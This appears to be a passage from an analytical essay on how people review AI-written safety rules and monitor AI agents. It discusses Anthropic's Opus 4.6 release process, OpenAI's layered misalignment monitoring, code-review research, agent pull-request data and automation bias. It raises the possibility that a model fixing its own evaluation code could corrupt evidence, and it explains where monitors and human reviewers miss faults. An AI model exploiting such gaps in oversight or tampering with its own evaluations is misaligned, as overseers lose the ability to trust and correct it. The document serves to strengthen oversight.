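The card's account of the debugging does not identify who reviewed the model's fixes, but the card is much clearer about who approved the release. Three specialist teams evaluated the model for particular dangerous capabilities and summarised their findings in a report. Another team, Alignment Stress Testing, independently reviewed and criticised the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the CEO then decided which safety standard the model required.

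These people had the authority to refuse, and a separate team was assigned to find weaknesses, which is a good sign. However, they were judging a report that depended on the code. Unless somebody else had checked the fixes, a subtle error could have passed through every stage even if everyone's decisions were reasonable.

Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out a higher risk level for automated AI research. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. A model can't easily corrupt this kind of evidence by changing test code. But the sample was small, and everyone in it worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

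### How OpenAI passes flagged cases to people

Models at OpenAI also watch other models at work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in late October, sets out the company's internal monitoring system in five parts:

1. Activation probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, form the first layer.
2. A model acts as a reviewer.
3. An AI agent investigates.
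4. A further automated investigation follows.
5. People respond.

The responders are meant to intervene before an incident escalates. Four automated layers come before them, so these people see a small selection of what the agents do, and models do much of the selecting.

In March 2026, LLMBase reported on an earlier version, in which a monitor reviewed conversations with OpenAI's coding agents, including the agents' reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of completion and gave each problem a severity level. Staff from two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response, then investigated possible anomalies. Around 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts that required human review, a number that two teams could realistically read.

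The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported, and some they had not. This is encouraging, but it only shows that the monitor is at least as good as employees who happen to notice something. A problem that both miss never reaches either team. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic, which is a more promising way to find such problems because an audit can include conversations the monitor did not flag.

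OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. For the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that it had introduced universal monitoring of the full record of what the model does, including its reasoning. It also reported adding an alignment evaluation that could block the model from internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside sandboxes and safeguards that block actions, so there are other defences besides the responders.

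Alert reviewers have a different job from someone who approves a rule, because they judge what an agent has already done. If they wrongly dismiss an alert, that directly affects only that case. But if they keep dismissing alerts of the same kind, someone may reasonably decide to make the monitor less sensitive, which would be a rule change.

The table compares the five arrangements.

| Item | Who writes it | Who reviews it | Who can overrule it |
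|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow guard | A model the user chooses | The user, according to the walkthrough; the documentation names nobody | Anyone who can edit the workflow |
| AWS policy | AWS's drafting model | The customer; for Dogwood policies, the owner of the source document | Anyone the customer allows to create or change policies |
| Preloop policy | A model set up in the customer's account | The user, or nobody if the user adds `--yes` | The user, before applying it |
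| Fixes to Opus 4.6's evaluation infrastructure | Opus 4.6, working with Anthropic staff | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for the fixes; the Responsible Scaling Officer and the CEO decide the model's safety standard |
| Alerts about OpenAI's internal agents | Monitoring models | In the March version, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response | The human responders |

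## How much can code reviewers read, and what do they miss?

Naming an approver helps only if that person can read the rules they are sent. Researchers have hardly studied how people review AI-written rules for agents, but they have studied code review for decades, which is similar. In both, someone proposes a change to a working system and another person reads it before it takes effect. On GitHub, a website where developers share code, the proposal is called a pull request, and accepting it merges the change into the shared code.

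### How fast can people read code?

One well-known set of limits on how much code reviewers can read comes from Smart Bear, a company that sold review software. Its tool, Code Collaborator, recorded 2,500 reviews of changes to Cisco's teleconferencing product by 50 Cisco developers over the ten months ending in May 2006. The tool logged how much code they read, how long they took and how many defects they found.

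Smart Bear reported on CM Crossroads, a website for software professionals, that reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change grew past 200 lines. It therefore advises reading no more than 200 lines at once, with 400 as the absolute maximum. It also advises reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. The developer Mike Conley's blog summary of the study says that reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found defects at a below-average rate 87% of the time. Smart Bear concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

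Smart Bear had a commercial interest in these results, which is a good reason to doubt its claim that quick, tool-based reviews are "effective and efficient". It is less of a reason to doubt the reading limits, since advice to slow down does little to sell software. Its founder, Jason Cohen, also pointed out to Dr. Dobb's that the developers were reviewing production code rather than taking part in an academic exercise.

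A bigger problem is that Smart Bear measured defects found per thousand lines without knowing how many defects the code contained, so its figures can't show what share reviewers caught. If a reviewer finds four defects in a change of 200 lines and four in a change of 800, the rate drops from 20 per thousand lines to 5. The reviewer may have got tired, but the longer change may also have consisted mostly of routine code with few defects. Reviewers probably do get worse as changes grow, but the exact cut-offs are less reliable. The Cisco developers don't seem to have kept to them. The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines each, although a few very large changes could account for much of that.

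Safety rules are usually far shorter. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would read a two-line rule such as the temporary-file exception in 18 seconds, which is too little time to check the code behind it or consider what it leaves out. A rule's length is therefore a poor guide to how long its review should take, and reviewers may hurry through short rules.

Smart Bear also noticed that in about 15% of the reviews the author had added notes for the reviewer beforehand, and that reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Authors might have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author had pointed out. After examining 300 of these reviews, the company favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and raised points the author had not mentioned.

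That is reassuring about notes written by people. But a language model can easily write a fluent explanation of any rule, so its explanation is weaker evidence that anyone has thought the rule through again. Reviewers who have come to trust the model may also be less likely to challenge what it writes.

### What do reviewers find?

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Managers and programmers most often gave finding defects as their main reason for doing reviews (44% of each group).

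Only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned defects, while 165 (29%) suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. Most of the defects were small slips in logic. Five comments in the whole sample (fewer than 1%) were about security. One senior developer described seeing reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems.

These percentages don't measure how many defects the reviewers missed. If the code was good, there may have been few to find. The sample also left out silent approvals, because it included only discussions with at least two comments. But the interviews support the view that reviewers missed defects. Several people complained that reviewers focused on easy mistakes, and others admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs in unfamiliar code.

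Reviewers struggled most to understand the change. Programmers thought that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review, and 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer. When the written description wasn't enough, reviewers talked to the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases. Someone reviewing a rule written by a model may have no such colleague to talk to. They can question the model, but it may not know about the customer complaint or near miss that prompted the rule.

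Google deals with the problem partly by keeping changes small. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on records of 9 million reviewed changes there, interviews with 12 people and a survey of 44. The median change was 24 lines long, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer. The median developer reviewed four changes a week, and 80% of reviewers handled fewer than ten. Half of all changes completed the entire process in under four hours.

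Graphite's *Critique and Gerrit* quotes several of these figures to argue that review at Google isn't slow. The figures are good evidence of that, but none of them measures how many faults got through. They do suggest that Google's system works with small changes and a light load for each reviewer. AI systems that write safety rules can easily keep each change small, but they write so quickly that they can give each reviewer a much heavier load.

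### Why is a missing case harder to see than a wrong line?

Reviewers usually look at a "diff", a display of the lines that a change adds and removes. This works well when one of those lines is wrong. Suppose a company wants a manager to approve any refund above $500, and a model writes this constraint for the customer-service agent:

block if the tool is `issue_refund` AND the amount is above 5000 AND no manager has approved

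The extra zero is a serious mistake, but a reviewer who knows the policy can compare the number on the screen with the one in the policy.

Now suppose the model writes 500, as it should, but the agent also has a tool called `issue_store_credit`. The agent can give a customer $2,000 in credit without approval. It can also split a $600 refund into two payments of $300. Every line of the rule is correct, and the diff contains no reference to store credit or repeated payments. To notice the gaps, the reviewer has to know the agent's other tools, imagine how it might use them, and realise that the rule doesn't cover those uses. Zwerdling and colleagues noted the same difficulty for experts who review their policy tool's output.

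Security reviews offer some evidence of how often people miss such gaps, because many security faults are protections the programmer left out. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These let an attacker run code in another user's browser, insert commands into the database, or use a malicious website to send requests in a logged-in user's name. None of the developers found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily better at finding them.

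Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist. Some of them may have been quicker to report a problem without being much better at telling dangerous code from safe code. A company that judged its rule reviewers only by the share of bad rules they catch could therefore reward those who also send back many good rules.

In another experiment, developers reviewed code that did not properly check user input. They were more likely to notice the fault when they could see an example of an attack. Many of those who missed it found it once the researchers warned them that it was there, but 60 participants still could not. Those who found it after the warning had probably been looking for other problems. The others may not have known what a proper check looks like, and more care would not have helped them. A specific question, such as "Can the agent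 pay a customer in any other way?", would probably help a rule reviewer more than a general instruction to be careful.

Reviewers do catch some omissions. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees said that most of the defects they found in reviews were logic errors in which the author had overlooked an unusual case. A reviewer can often spot such a case by working through the code on the screen. The store-credit gap is harder to spot because the evidence for it is elsewhere, in the list of the agent's tools.

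### How often do people review what AI agents write?

All this research describes people reviewing other people's code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote. They come from the AIDev dataset, which covers 2,807 fairly popular GitHub projects between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI's Codex wrote about 65% of the pull requests, and Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code wrote the rest.

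About 61% of the requests had no recorded review at all. Another 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, and the remaining 16% showed some human involvement. These figures alone don't establish that people stop reviewing code when a machine writes it. Duma and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, between agent-written and human-written requests in the repositories (projects' shared code stores) for which the collection contained both.

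| | All agent-written requests | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Any human review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human-written ones. In the remaining repositories, they took part in reviewing only about 10% of the agents' requests, which lowers the average for the whole collection to 16%. That average is therefore not evidence that people neglect a change because an AI agent wrote it. Many of the remaining repositories may have a single owner and nobody else to review anything. The collection has no human-written requests from these repositories, so we can't check whether their owners treat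 human contributors differently.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one repository, `mochilang/mochi`, supplied 8,913 of the requests, more than a quarter. If none of those had a recorded review, excluding them would lower the unreviewed share from 61% to 47% and raise the share with human review from 16% to 22%.

The comparison makes AI authorship look less important, but about 70% of the changes in the shared repositories had no visible human review, whether a person or an AI wrote them. A company that puts AI-written rules through its normal review process may be giving them as little review as everything else.

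People also reviewed agent-written and human-written requests differently. About 26% of their comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written requests. People wrote about 43 comments for every 100 agent-written requests and 74 for every 100 human-written ones, not counting these instructions or messages to other automated tools. These totals still include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

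Projects merged many of the agents' changes without any visible human comment. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that projects merged 71.5% of the same 33,596 requests, or about 24,000. Duma and colleagues found human involvement in only 5,350 of the 33,596. So even if projects merged all 5,350, they also merged at least 18,600 others without a recorded comment from a human reviewer.

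Some people may have read a change carefully and merged it without comment, which Duma and colleagues had to count as no review. Developers also start Codex, Cursor and Claude Code themselves, so some may have read the code before the pull request existed. The records don't show who did this and who merged the change unread. They also predate the latest agents, whose code is presumably better, which gives reviewers less to object to but may also make them less likely to read it.

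In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 pull requests from the AIDev collection in detail. In 79% of the 364 merged pull requests, they saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. People had visibly shaped the result in only 15%, and the rest were unclear.

Peralta and colleagues drew these requests from a set of 9,799 that they call "human-reviewed". That is nearly twice as many as Duma and colleagues found with any human involvement in a larger set. Peralta and colleagues removed requests that only bots had reviewed, but they probably kept many that had no recorded review. The 79% is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a person reads an agent's change.

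The rejections are also hard to interpret. Of 353 rejected requests, 36% contained a clear failure by the agent, 31% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining third had no visible reason for rejection. A team that wanted to learn from its rejected safety rules would need to record why it rejected them, which GitHub projects often don't do.

### Do people look harder at security changes?

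Perhaps reviewers skim routine code and save their attention for changes that could do real damage. Siddiq and colleagues searched the AIDev collection for security terms, read the 2,598 pull requests they found, and confirmed that 1,293 were about security. Projects merged 61.5% of the closed security requests, compared with 77.3% of other agent-written requests. The median time to close was 3.9 hours for security requests and under seven minutes for the rest. Security requests also drew more than twice as many comments.

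Siddiq and colleagues take this as a sign of heightened scrutiny, but in their own figures much of the difference appears to come from size. Security requests touched about twice as many files and had longer descriptions. When the researchers compared requests with descriptions of similar length, the gap disappeared for short and medium ones, with merge rates of around 86% for security and 84% for everything else. It remained only for requests with long descriptions, where 53% of security requests were merged, compared with 60% of the others. Reviewers may be more careful with large security changes, but there is little sign that they reject small ones more often.

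This matters because a safety rule is often a small change. The closest match in the data is a category of 127 closed requests that altered security settings, access rules or policies. They had the shortest median time to closure of any security category, at about 52 minutes, compared with almost ten hours for new security features. The low median may partly reflect Codex's share of the requests. Codex wrote more than a third of them, and its security requests typically closed within six minutes whatever they were about. A few of the policy changes stayed open for so long that the category also had the highest average time. Time to closure includes hours when a request was waiting, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

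Projects merged 79% of human-written security pull requests from the same repositories, compared with 61.5% for agents. Reviewers may well trust people more, but Siddiq and colleagues did not match the requests by size, so the agents' requests may just have been harder to accept.

### How do reviewers feel about agents' code?

Reviewers describe themselves as more cautious than the merge records suggest. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They asked how willing respondents would be to accept various kinds of change without further explanation if all the automated tests had passed.

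| Kind of change | Likely to accept if a person wrote it | Likely to accept if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop was for reorganised code. Passing tests are poor evidence that reorganised code still behaves the same, because the tests may never have examined some of that behaviour. Reviewers should be just as suspicious of the claim that nothing has changed when a model "simplifies" a set of safety rules.

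The survey probably exaggerates the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI-written changes always came after the one about human-written changes, and it asked specifically about extra explanation from a human. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are therefore upper limits. They received only 261 responses after emailing thousands of developers and advertising on LinkedIn, and people fed up with AI-written code may have been more willing to answer.

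Many respondents sounded fed up. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. A quarter said low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a major problem. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work a reviewer faces when code arrives without a reason, proper testing or a person who will take responsibility for it.

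Some of the change was in tone. Among the 195 people who gave a substantive answer about how they communicate, 28% described becoming more direct or less interested in teaching the author. One wrote, "AI reviews are purely transactional. I can be totally blunt". This may be an advantage for safety rules, since a reviewer who would hesitate to embarrass a colleague can reject a model's work without that worry. But reviewers teach because they expect the author to improve, and if they stop explaining their rejections, the people who maintain the rule-writing system lose a useful source of corrections.

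Other respondents had few complaints when someone they trusted had checked the code and took responsibility for it. Of the 200 who described a real change in their habits, 63% said they now checked more actively, such as by running the code themselves or reading the tests closely. If they do this in practice, the same habits would be good for reviewing rules. But these checks take time, and the same people report having more to review.

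### Can two reviewers keep up with 200 rule changes a week?

Suppose a company's AI systems propose 200 rule changes a week, and a proper reading of each takes 15 minutes. That comes to 50 hours of reading. The company has two reviewers who can each give it 20 hours, so together they can read 160 changes:

unread changes added each week = 200 − (40 hours × 60 ÷ 15 minutes) = 40

After four weeks, 160 changes are waiting, which is a full week's work for both reviewers. From then on, if they take the changes in order, each new one waits more than a week. AWS's system deletes a draft after seven days, so it would start deleting drafts that no one had read. In a system that keeps its drafts, the queue would reach 2,080 after a year, or 13 weeks of work.

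The reviewers could instead keep up by spending 12 minutes on each change rather than 15, but they may then have much less time to look for faults. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees said that understanding the code takes up most of the reviewing time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand a rule and spends the other five looking for faults, a 12-minute review leaves only two minutes for the search, a cut of 60%. A reviewer who spends less time on understanding the rule may not understand it well enough to see what is missing.

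Even the plan of 15 minutes per change is optimistic. Each reviewer would read 80 changes a week, 20 times as many as the median developer at Google, though Google's developers also write their own code. Those 20 hours a week come to four hours of close reading every working day, which would take three or four sessions under Smart Bear's limit of 60 to 90 minutes. The plan also leaves no time to ask questions, run tests or reread a rule after the model has revised it.

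A third reviewer with 20 hours to spare would raise capacity to 240 changes a week. That would clear the backlog, but it would grow again if the AI systems produced over a fifth more changes. The company could also decide that some changes don't need a full reading by a person, or give part of the work to an AI reviewer. If it does nothing, the queue will visibly grow. Shorter readings are harder to notice, because an approval after two minutes looks the same in the records as one after 15.

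## Why do people accept what a machine proposes?

A reviewer who spends the full 15 minutes on a rule change can still approve a bad one. In several experiments, people followed a machine's wrong suggestion even though the right answer was on the screen in front of them. Psychologists offer several explanations, each suggesting a different remedy. The participants in these experiments flew simulated planes, checked figures in tables or looked for letters on a screen. None reviewed safety rules for AI agents, so the results apply to rule reviewers only to the extent that the tasks are similar.

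### Automation bias

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that watched the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched several gauges and a map. Over eight sessions of about eight minutes each, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, by pressing a button. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

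The aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments never were. Even so, those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed only 0.18. Psychologists call these errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

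Overestimating the aid's accuracy doesn't explain this. On average, the students thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

A rule reviewer could overlook what a model leaves out or accept what it gets wrong. If a model lists the risks of a refund rule but omits store credit, the reviewer may never think of it. If the model recommends a limit of $5,000 when the policy sets it at $500, the reviewer may approve the rule even with the policy open on screen.

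In the NASA report, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for students without it. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that students without the aid did better, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop helping once it failed on about 20% of events. Like the F1 score, this calculation ignores how much harm each mistake does.

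*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains such errors mainly through attention. People become complacent about an automated task when they have several things to do at once and manual work competes for their attention. Skitka's students were in this position, because the joystick task never stopped. However, students with the aid did not follow the target significantly better than those without it, though one might expect them to if they had simply moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. If the attention account is right, someone who reviews rules between meetings and other coding work is at greater risk of these errors than someone who sets aside an hour for the review.

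### The effort of disagreeing

Approving a rule usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean writing an explanation or a better rule. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether such a difference in effort matters. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the workers believed an AI system had extracted, and they had to judge whether it was correct. To reject a figure, half the workers only had to click "incorrect", while the other half also had to type in the right value.

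Workers who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but there was no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have made people more reluctant to object, whether the figure was right or wrong.

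That could still be a bad trade-off for safety rules, since wrongly rejecting a rule mostly wastes time. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them. A company could do the same by letting reviewers reject a rule without repairing it. Asking for a short reason with every decision, including approvals, might also bring the effort of approving closer to that of rejecting, although it would slow the easy cases.

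The accuracy figures are low. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, so a worker who clicked "incorrect" every time would have scored 57%. Workers caught 82% of slips such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only if they understood the rules for what counts as a valid figure. For those errors, lack of knowledge probably mattered more than lack of effort. A rule reviewer may likewise spot a misspelled tool name but miss an exception that conflicts with the purpose of the policy.

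Workers who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no clear difference. This is mild evidence against the idea that early correct suggestions lead reviewers to trust a model, but three tables are a very short history compared with months of mostly good rules.

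### When bad proposals are rare

If most AI-written rules are good, reviewers seldom see a bad one, and people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that, in their study, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

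Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. They used two measures from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to raise an alarm. For a rule reviewer, let H be the share of bad rules the reviewer rejects and F the share of good rules the reviewer rejects. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve:

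sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Someone with a higher criterion needs stronger evidence before objecting. Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, the criterion rose sharply (a standardised difference of 1.80) but sensitivity did not reliably change (0.13). People could still tell targets from harmless items, but they were more inclined to say that nothing was there.

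Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 checks 1,000 rule changes, of which 20 are bad.

| Criterion | Bad rules rejected | Bad rules approved | Good rules rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 3 | 155 | 158 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 32 |

The reviewer makes far fewer mistakes with the higher criterion, so the shift is sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. But the shift also more than triples the number of bad rules approved. The lower criterion is better only if approving a bad rule does at least 19 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. This seems likely for a rule that protects a production database, though a reviewer whose colleagues complain about every delay may disagree.

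A particular kind of fault can be much rarer than faults in general. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, studied millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some players may not have learned what the rarest items looked like. Similarly, someone reviewing rules who has never seen a symbolic link make a script delete the wrong files is unlikely to look for one.

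The effect may be weaker in rule review. The criterion rose more when people learned after every answer whether they were right, and rule reviewers rarely find out so quickly. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people start to count borderline cases as examples of the rare category. Deciding whether a rule is too permissive is arguably more like classification than like searching for a gun in a suitcase. Caruso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect is probably smaller than their average.

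### Fading attention

Watching for rare events is often boring. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours and report each time it made an occasional double jump. They missed roughly one in six of these jumps in the first half-hour and roughly one in four after that. Researchers have since found similar declines in many other monotonous tasks, and call the effect the vigilance decrement.

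Observers in Mackworth's clock test had only a moment to notice each signal. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in medical screening, by contrast, the image stays in view until the expert moves on. A proposed rule also stays in view, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can read it again. The clock test is therefore a better model of someone watching an agent's actions scroll past in real time than of someone reviewing a rule.

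Even so, reviewers have to notice that they have stopped paying attention. The two reviewers in the earlier example, who each read rules for four hours a day, would probably get worse towards the end of a session. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their ten-table task may have been too short to reveal fatigue.

### Are experts any different?

Most of these participants were students or online workers with little reason to care about the result. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report that nine studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations found automation bias and four did not. All four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Some of the nine also tested experts on similarly realistic tasks, but their evidence of automation bias was much weaker.

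The count is a little unreliable, because the list of nine includes one study twice and the breakdown by type of participant adds up to ten. The pattern is still plausible, but it doesn't show why experts did better. They knew more, cared more about the outcome and were often doing a different kind of task. Ziadeh and Knoche favour motivation as the explanation. However, Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, although it was only £0.75 and went only to the top 10%.

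Professionals are susceptible too. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how rarity affected them. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher suggests that rarity could account for about half of the breast cancers that screening misses. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots in a flight simulator also made errors of omission and commission.

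Rule reviewers are a mixed group. A security engineer who reviews constraints for an agent their own team runs is much like the experts in the survey. The engineer knows the system, will have to deal with any damage, and can often test a suspicion. A non-technical AWS customer who approves a policy in Cedar is closer to Beck's online workers, who could check the digits but didn't know the rules behind them.

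The engineer may also be less of an expert than the job title implies, because someone who knows how to secure a network may not know every tool that a particular agent can use. Ziadeh and Knoche add that automation bias was common in studies where people had to predict something from incomplete information, and reviewing a rule partly involves predicting what an agent will try. The security engineers in Kholkar and Ahuja's study, who deployed incomplete AI-written prompts after minimal edits, were experts doing something close to their own job. It seems reasonable to expect less automation bias from such engineers than from students, but not to rely on expertise alone.

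### Which remedies work?

Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Letting them form a view first can lead to more appropriate reliance and more accurate decisions, though Ziadeh and Knoche give no figures for the size of the benefit. A rule reviewer could list the actions the policy should block before opening the model's draft. This would be especially useful for finding omissions, because the list wouldn't depend on what the model included. But if it added five minutes to each 15-minute review, the two reviewers with 40 hours between them could handle only 120 of the 200 changes that arrive each week, instead of 160.

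Studies conflict on whether explanations help people work with AI. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a benefit, and one of its experiments randomly assigned 430 non-experts to work with an AI system with explanations, one without, or no AI. Ziadeh and Knoche found other studies in which explanations only added to people's workload. Beck and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

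An explanation probably helps most when the reviewer can check it quickly. A reviewer can easily check a link to the exact sentence in the company's refund policy, but not a fluent paragraph about why the rule is safe.

Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. A company therefore can't assume that putting a reviewer's name on an approval will improve the review. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so a reviewer who sincerely recalls checking a rule may be wrong.

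**Training.** Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies at once on 144 students. Some worked alone and others in pairs, and half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. They also received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify them | 3.31 |
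| Told to verify them and taught about errors of omission and commission | 2.59 |

A short briefing about the errors was the only measure that made a significant difference, reducing errors of commission by about a third compared with the usual training. The EU's AI Act lends this approach some support, since it calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware of automation bias. But the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. They began the task soon after the briefing, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect would last for months.

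Neither the "Verify" label nor a second person had any effect, although the second person was also busy with multiplication problems. A company that adds "Please review carefully" to its approval screen, or asks a busy colleague to sign as well, shouldn't expect much from either.

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and telling people whether each answer was right. People then found more rare targets but raised more false alarms.

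*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit without a noticeable rise in false alarms. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary screens contained one. The researchers added 50 screens with feedback to 250 ordinary ones, either in a block or scattered among them. Students found more of the ordinary targets in both versions. They also took longer to decide that no target was there (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76).

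The benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common, and it depended on how closely the planted targets resembled real ones. Planting many copies of the extra-zero mistake might therefore do little to help rule reviewers notice a missing tool. The same proportion of planted items would also add 40 bad rules to a weekly queue of 200, or ten more hours of reading at 15 minutes each. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

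## How can a real approval be told from a rubber stamp?

Planted faults can be used to measure how attentive reviewers are, whether or not the faults also make them more attentive. An approval rate can't be used this way. Suppose a reviewer approves 97% of rule changes. If 97% of the changes are good, that is the right rate, and a stricter reviewer would reject some good ones. But someone who hardly reads the changes and rejects a few at random could have the same rate.

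Let H and F again stand for the shares of bad and good changes that a reviewer rejects, and let p be the share of changes that are bad:

approval rate = 1 − [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

The company sees only the approval rate, which many combinations of p, H and F would produce. The table compares two invented reviewers who each receive 1,000 changes, 30 of them bad.

| Reviewer | Changes approved | Bad changes stopped | Good changes rejected | Planted faults stopped, out of 50 |
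|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 970 | 27 of 30 | 3 of 970 | 45 |
| Rejects 3% at random | 970 | about 1 of 30 | about 29 of 970 | 1 or 2 |

The company can't fill in the third and fourth columns, because if it already knew which changes were bad it wouldn't need a reviewer. It does know which faults it planted, and five would usually be enough to tell these two people apart, since the careful one would stop at least four about 92% of the time and the careless one almost never would. But the company would have to plant more than a hundred to tell a reviewer who catches 90% of faults from one who catches 80%. It would also need to track the approval rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted fault.

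Hospital records show that a simple rate can be badly misleading. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn about an allergy or a dangerous dose, and the doctor can override the warning, much as a developer clicks "Yes" on a permission prompt. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. In one of these studies, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney-related alerts. Clinicians who checked the overrides against published guidelines judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney-related ones.

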